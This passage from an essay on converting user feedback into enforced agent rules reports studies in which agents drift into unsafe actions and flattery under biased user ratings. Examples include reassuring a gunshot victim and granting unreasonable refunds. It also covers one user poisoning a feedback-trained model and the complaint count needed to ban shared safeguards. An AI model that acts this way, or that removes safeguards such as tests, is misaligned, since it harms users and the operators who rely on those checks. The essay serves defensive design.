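| Hit count | 14 matches in three months; the agent finished 6 of those 14 tasks | Whether the rule does anything, and whether it gets in the way |
| Overrides | The developer allowed 8 of the 14 calls, each time because the cache was corrupt. | Whether to rewrite the rule or relax it |
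| Expiry date | 3 June, or earlier if the build stops using the cache | When somebody has to look at the rule again |

In this case, the overrides show that the rule needs an exception for corrupt caches. If the rule were deleted, the agent could clear a healthy cache and force an hour-long rebuild, but leaving the rule unchanged would keep interrupting necessary repairs.

The software can also use the hit count and overrides to choose between warning, asking and blocking. If the developer overrode 8 of 14 matches, at most six, or 43%, were calls the developer wanted to stop. The true share may be lower, because the developer may not have noticed every false block. If an unwanted deletion wastes 20 minutes, the software should ask, according to the earlier table. If it wastes the full hour, the threshold for blocking falls to about 36%, so a block is justified only if all six remaining matches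 were correct.

ThumbGate already stores part of this. According to *Your AI agent is a supply chain attack surface*, each block shows the pattern that matched, whether the rule came from a person or from feedback, how to bypass it, and how often it has fired. ThumbGate also lets users mark whether the agent chose the wrong action or carried out the right one badly. This part of the reason is useful because a ban suits a wrong action, while a right action done badly needs its details corrected.

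The software should not simply delete a rule when it expires. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and never automatically removing instructions that protect safety. When an ordinary rule expires, the software can start asking the developer about the action instead of blocking it. The next time the agent tries to delete the cache, the developer can allow it, or refuse and explain why. That explanation gives the rule a current reason, even if the rule began as a click with no reason attached.

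## Rules that carry one user's quirks or remove a safeguard

A rule can match what the user wanted exactly and still do harm. A good record lets a maintainer check whether the rule reflects the original complaint, but somebody still has to decide whether software should enforce a complaint like that. The answer depends mainly on who bears the consequences:

| Case | Example | Who bears the harm |
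|---|---|---|
| A harmless quirk that binds only its owner's agent | The developer's own agent never pushes on a Friday. | The developer, if anyone |
| A quirk that binds other people's agents | No agent in the company pushes on a Friday. | Colleagues who never asked for the rule |
| A preference that removes a safeguard | The agent never runs the full test suite. | The developer, and everyone who relies on the code |

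If a team inherits one developer's ban on running the test suite, the rule binds people who never asked for it and makes their agents less safe.

### The case for letting users shape their own agents

A developer who doesn't want an agent to push code on Fridays doesn't need to justify the rule. If the rule is foolish, the developer loses some time and can delete it. They may have a reason nobody else could guess, such as a colleague who releases the software every Friday night. The default the rule replaces isn't necessarily right for them either, since it reflects what a company expected most of its users to want.

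Agents are also poor at guessing what a particular person wants. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 771 tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. The models completed 6–9% of the tasks without any memory of the user, and 18–27% when they could look up that user's own preferences. Some gain was inevitable because the benchmark rewards agents for following preferences, but its size shows how little the models could work out for themselves.

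OpenAI gives user choice similar weight in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the request outranks the default that discourages abuse.

This argument is strongest for rules that a user knowingly chose. If software guessed a rule from a click, it has to show the user that rule before enforcing it, or at the latest when the rule first blocks something.

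The argument also depends on the user being the one harmed by a bad choice. If the developer in the build repair bans the test suite to save forty minutes, colleagues may receive code that doesn't work, even though the rule binds only the developer's agent.

### When a quirk spreads to other users

Companies often let several people's agents share a memory, so that what one person teaches an agent helps the rest. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this does harm even when everyone means well. In their example, a user counting hospital patients explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves the definition. A later user who means the calendar year asks for the same count and gets 2 instead of 0, with no sign of an error.

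The researchers wrote conventions of this kind for two agents running on GPT-4o, one that queries hospital databases and one that works in the messaging service Slack. They then gave the agents related tasks from other users, all of which the agents had completed correctly without the convention. With the convention in shared memory, the result changed in 57% of the Slack runs, and in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases. The rate would be lower across all of a team's work, because most tasks would be unrelated to the convention.

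Yang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each interaction before the agent stored it, removing personal conventions and saving nothing if it could not separate them from the useful content. This cut the rate on Slack from 57% to 6%, but on one of the hospital databases only from 71% to 33%. The hospital agent's memory included program code as well as text, and a convention can remain in the code after it is removed from the description. An enforced rule is a program, so rewording its description would not change what it blocks.

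Labeling preferences with their owners' names did not solve the problem either. In one of Hu and colleagues' conditions, agents could see other users' labeled preferences, along with an instruction that these did not override the current user's. In about 3.4% of the failed tasks where an agent had seen another user's preferences, it applied one of them and broke the current user's requirement. The rate varied by model, reaching 10.7% for Gemma 4 on coding tasks. One agent had to end its function names in "_y" but wrote "fn_gcd_chx" because another user wanted "chx" in every name. Another booked and paid for a business-class flight when the task required economy. A language model identified such cases and may have missed some.

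A separate small test suggests why models don't discard another user's preferences. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports ten trials with Llama-3.1-8B. By the tenth turn, the model had corrected every false fact in its stored state but still followed every stored preference and instruction. A model may know enough to reject a false fact, but it can't use general knowledge to check whether this user wants "chx" in function names.

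Hu and colleagues got better results by enforcing the restriction in software. An agent can search only the current user's preferences, but all users share procedures that list which preferences to check. On the coding tasks, this design scored 1.3 to 7.6 points higher (out of 100) than sharing everything with labels, depending on the model. A rule-writing tool could do something similar. After one developer objects to a push, the tool could have colleagues' agents find out whether their own users want to approve pushes, instead of giving those agents a ban.

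Sharing a rule can also reveal private information, because a good record includes the user's own words and a link to the full run. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that found leaks between users occurred because searches of a shared memory returned another person's entries. A tool that shares a rule should therefore include only a short reason that the user has approved, and leave the original conversation with that user.

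### How a ban can make an agent less safe

Thumbs-downs produce prohibitions, which may seem reassuring because limiting an agent's options might make it less useful but supposedly can't make it more dangerous.

That is true if the agent does nothing whenever a rule blocks it, and if doing nothing is safe. Usually the agent does something else. Under the shield formula in the first section, the probability of the forbidden calls moves to the remaining ones. Let D be the average harm from the agent's next call before the ban, f the probability that the agent would have chosen a forbidden call, and d_F the average harm from those forbidden calls. After the ban, the average harm is

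$$D' = \frac{D - f\,d_F}{1-f} \qquad\text{so}\qquad D' - D = \frac{f}{1-f}\,\big(D - d_F\big)$$

A ban therefore increases expected harm whenever the forbidden calls are safer than the agent's average call, which is nearly always true of safeguards such as asking for confirmation.

Suppose an agent tidies up after each repair. It asks before deleting a folder 60% of the time, deletes without asking 30% of the time, and leaves the folder alone 10% of the time. One folder in 50 holds the only copy of somebody's work. When the agent asks about such a folder, the developer carelessly approves the deletion one time in ten. The table shows what happens over 1,000 folders:

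| Rule | Asks first | Deletes at once | Leaves the folder | Irreplaceable folders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 300 | 100 | 7.2 |
| Never delete without asking | 857 | 0 | 143 | 1.7 |
| Never ask before deleting | 0 | 750 | 250 | 15 |

Both rules are prohibitions, but one cuts the losses by three-quarters and the other doubles them. At a minute per question, the ban on asking saves the developer ten hours. If each lost folder holds 40 hours of work, the extra losses come to 312 hours. A real agent may ask more often about folders that look important, in which case the ban would do even more damage.

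A developer would understandably complain about the questions. The agent asks 600 of them without any rule, and 588 concern folders that nobody needed, so asking looks pointless 98% of the time. The thumbs-down is sincere, the software attributes it to the right action, and the rule matches exactly what the developer meant, so checks on attribution or wording would not catch the problem.

Other safeguards are just as easy to ban. A developer tired of waiting may object to the test suite, and one who dislikes clutter may object to backup copies. A customer may object when a support agent hands the conversation to a human. Refusals are replies rather than tool calls, but software that checks final replies could reject a refusal and require another answer, as TellOnce does when it has an agent revise a reply. The experiments on refusals, the ratings of Meta's chatbot and the flattery that followed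 training on users' ratings all suggest that people often rate an AI lower for being cautious.

A tool can screen for such rules by checking whether the disliked action changes anything outside the agent. Asking questions, reading and running tests normally don't, so banning them may save time but prevents no direct damage. The tool could treat a complaint about one of these actions as a request to do it less often or on a smaller scale, for example by running only the tests that cover the edited files. Exceptions include a test suite that sends real emails or runs up a large bill for rented computers.

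Developers can also make the safeguard a condition of the dangerous action. If a rule forbids pushing code until the tests have passed and a user then bans the tests, the agent can't push at all. The developer will notice this the same day and can resolve the conflict. If the agent runs the tests by default but no rule requires them, the ban stops the tests and the agent keeps pushing untested code.

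### What agents learn from users who reward shortcuts

No published experiment has enforced rules from users who dislike safeguards, but two have studied agents that remember such users' reactions. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and food safety, and 83 tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email. Each agent had a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries. Some misleading entries recorded a past success without the necessary warning, such as a painkiller that worked, with no mention of who should avoid it.

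Every case ran for three rounds of related requests, and the agent stored its own response after each round. In one condition, a language model also played a biased user. It gave negative feedback to safe responses that cost the user something and positive feedback to risky shortcuts. A judge model then decided whether each response was unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe responses in the third round:

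| Model | Questions: no feedback | Questions: biased feedback | Tool tasks: no feedback | Tool tasks: biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59% | 78% | 69% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 77% | 83% | 88% |

On the questions, biased feedback made all nine models in the study less safe by the third round. The figures without feedback are high largely because of the misleading memories. With no memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to only 21% of the third-round questions. Comparing the columns is therefore more informative than looking at the totals. The biased user was also perfectly consistent, which real users are not, and newer models may be more resistant.

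Instructions to treat memories critically lost much of their effect under biased feedback. With the instructions alone, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions, and adding biased feedback raised this to 65%. Agents did better when they could also search the web and correct their own memories. With these tools, GPT-5's rate of unsafe answers was 46% with biased feedback and 22% without it.

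In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied high ratings as the source of the problem. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the previously successful approach was wrong. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, acted against the user's or business's interests in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested did so in any of the cases.

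The researchers also let a customer-service agent accumulate its own history over 100 simulated conversations and tested it with ten requests after every ten conversations. Its safety held steady until it collapsed at conversation 60. According to the logs, the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it linked refunds with good ratings. Ten test requests are too few to measure the change precisely, but one rewarded mistake seems to have been enough to cause the collapse.

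Telling agents to treat memories only as reference and to decide independently reduced unsafe behaviour in the written cases from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. Such a reminder would not loosen an enforced rule, but an agent could never learn to offer refunds from a ban. A ban could only remove a step that stands in the way of a refund, such as asking for the receipt, which is the sort of step customers dislike.

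Safety can decline even when nobody rewards shortcuts. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents completed only harmless tasks, stored what they learned, and then faced harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of the harmful requests after storing experience, on all three benchmarks. On one set of requests for a web-browsing agent, the share rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 17% and 38%, so longer prompts did not cause the increase.

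Their explanation is that experience of successful tasks describes how to act but contains almost nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more of it made agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless. When the memory also included past refusals of harmful requests, agents became safer but began to refuse harmless requests too.

A list of bans is more like those stored refusals than a store of successful workflows, so bans on harmful actions should avoid the drift towards acting but cause more false blocks. Bans on safeguards would have the opposite effect, and both kinds of ban have the same format.

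### Whether one person can corrupt shared rules

Training on pooled feedback offers less protection against a determined individual than the number of users suggests. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, who can only write prompts and vote on the replies, can change a feedback-trained model for everyone. The altered models repeated false claims and produced insecure code, while their scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and don't show how well a large company's filters would block such an attack. But the paper cites evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, a larger user base may not dilute their effect.

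Shared rules are probably easier to corrupt than a trained model, but also easier to repair. If software bans an action for everybody after three complaints, regardless of who makes them, one person can switch off a company's tests by complaining three times. The ban takes effect immediately in every task, but a maintainer can trace it to those complaints and delete it. False claims in a trained model may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask a question that exposes them.

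Counting exposures makes the attack much harder. Suppose other users have seen an action N times and complained about a share q of those occasions, and the software bans the action when the share reaches r. Somebody who adds x exposures and complains about every one of them succeeds only if

$$x \ge \frac{N\,(r-q)}{1-r}$$

With 10,000 exposures, an ordinary complaint rate of 1% and a limit of 10%, the attacker needs 1,000 complaints. If the software also counts each person only once, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts. The protection grows with the number of exposures, so it is weakest for rare actions, such as restoring a database from a backup.

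None of this protects a safeguard that many users sincerely dislike. If developers object 12% of the times an agent runs the full test suite, the action exceeds the 10% limit even without an attacker.

### Protections and who pays for them

| Protection | Does it stop quirks from spreading? | Does it keep safeguards in place? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that feedback cannot change | No | Yes, for everything on the list | Users with a good reason for an exception |
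| Rules confined to their author | Yes | No, the author can still remove them | Colleagues, who have to learn each lesson themselves |
| Human approval before sharing | Usually | Only when the reviewer recognises the risk | The reviewer, and users who wait for a useful rule |
| A fixed order of authority | Only where a higher-ranking rule prevents it | Yes, if a higher level requires them | Users whose needs the higher levels did not foresee |

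Greptile's code reviewer puts a fixed limit on what user feedback can silence. Teams can silence comments about formatting, naming or import order, but not comments about security vulnerabilities, memory leaks, infinite loops, null pointer exceptions (crashes caused by using a value that doesn't exist) or missing checks on user input. Teams that receive false alarms of these kinds therefore can't stop them by downvoting. If the reviewer mistakes a security flaw for a matter of code organisation, feedback can still silence comments about it.

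For an agent, the list would contain actions instead of comments: asking before irreversible steps, running tests before a push, making backups, refusing harmful requests and handing over to a person. Someone working on a throwaway project has good reason to skip some of these. A temporary exception requested in words would serve them better than a permanent rule based on a click, and it would expire before the project became important.

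Confining rules to their author is the simplest way to stop quirks from spreading, but it makes colleagues repeat each other's mistakes. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with web-browsing agents, sharing procedures raised the proportion of correct steps by 4.1 percentage points when users had no history with the website, by 1.3 points when they had it for about half of the tasks, and not at all when they had it for nearly all of them. If bans behave like procedures, keeping rules private hurts newcomers most. Bad material also did more harm when it was shared. Replacing expert demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, including failed ones, lowered the sharing system's score by 5.9 points and the private system's by 1.5.

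Human approval lets a team keep the useful rules and reject the quirks. *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a request from a Cursor customer, proposes that an agent first check each learned rule against the team's existing ones for duplicates and contradictions. A person then reviews the rule as a proposed code change. Once they accept it, the team switches off the original so that only one copy remains. Bugbot averages 0.4 learned rules per repository, so if each rule takes five minutes, the work takes only two minutes per repository.

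Who reviews a rule matters more than how long the review takes. A developer who shares the user's dislike of waiting for tests may approve a ban on them. Rules that affect a safeguard should go to whoever would deal with the consequences, such as the person who repairs the live service when a faulty change gets through.

Published model specifications offer a ready-made order of authority. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to obey users and developers (companies that build products on the model, often called operators), except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels of authority from highest to lowest as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI's own hard rules sit at the root and system levels, where neither operators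 nor users can override them. OpenAI keeps these rules relatively few and makes most of its policies defaults that others can change, because every hard rule restricts somebody's freedom.

This order covers only the model's decisions, not what a hook blocks. Suppose an operator requires tests before every push, but a user's thumbs-down has produced a hook that bans running tests. The model correctly follows the operator's instruction and tries to run the tests, but the hook blocks the call. The user's thumbs-down has therefore overridden the operator's instruction, contrary to the specification.

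The software that enforces rules therefore needs an order of authority of its own. Let P be the set of calls that the model's developer or the operator has protected. The calls that the agent may not make are then

$$F(h) = F_{\text{developer}}(h)\,\cup\,F_{\text{operator}}(h)\,\cup\,\big(F_{\text{user}}(h)\setminus P\big)$$

where the developer is the company that makes the model. Users can forbid whatever they like except the calls in P, so the developer can still ban pushes on a Friday but not the tests. When a click leads to a rule against a protected call, the software should tell the user why it will not enforce the rule, and pass the complaint to the operator, who can make the tests faster. The set P includes only what somebody thought to protect. If the operator forgets about backups, any user can ban them, and the loss falls on whoever needs the files.
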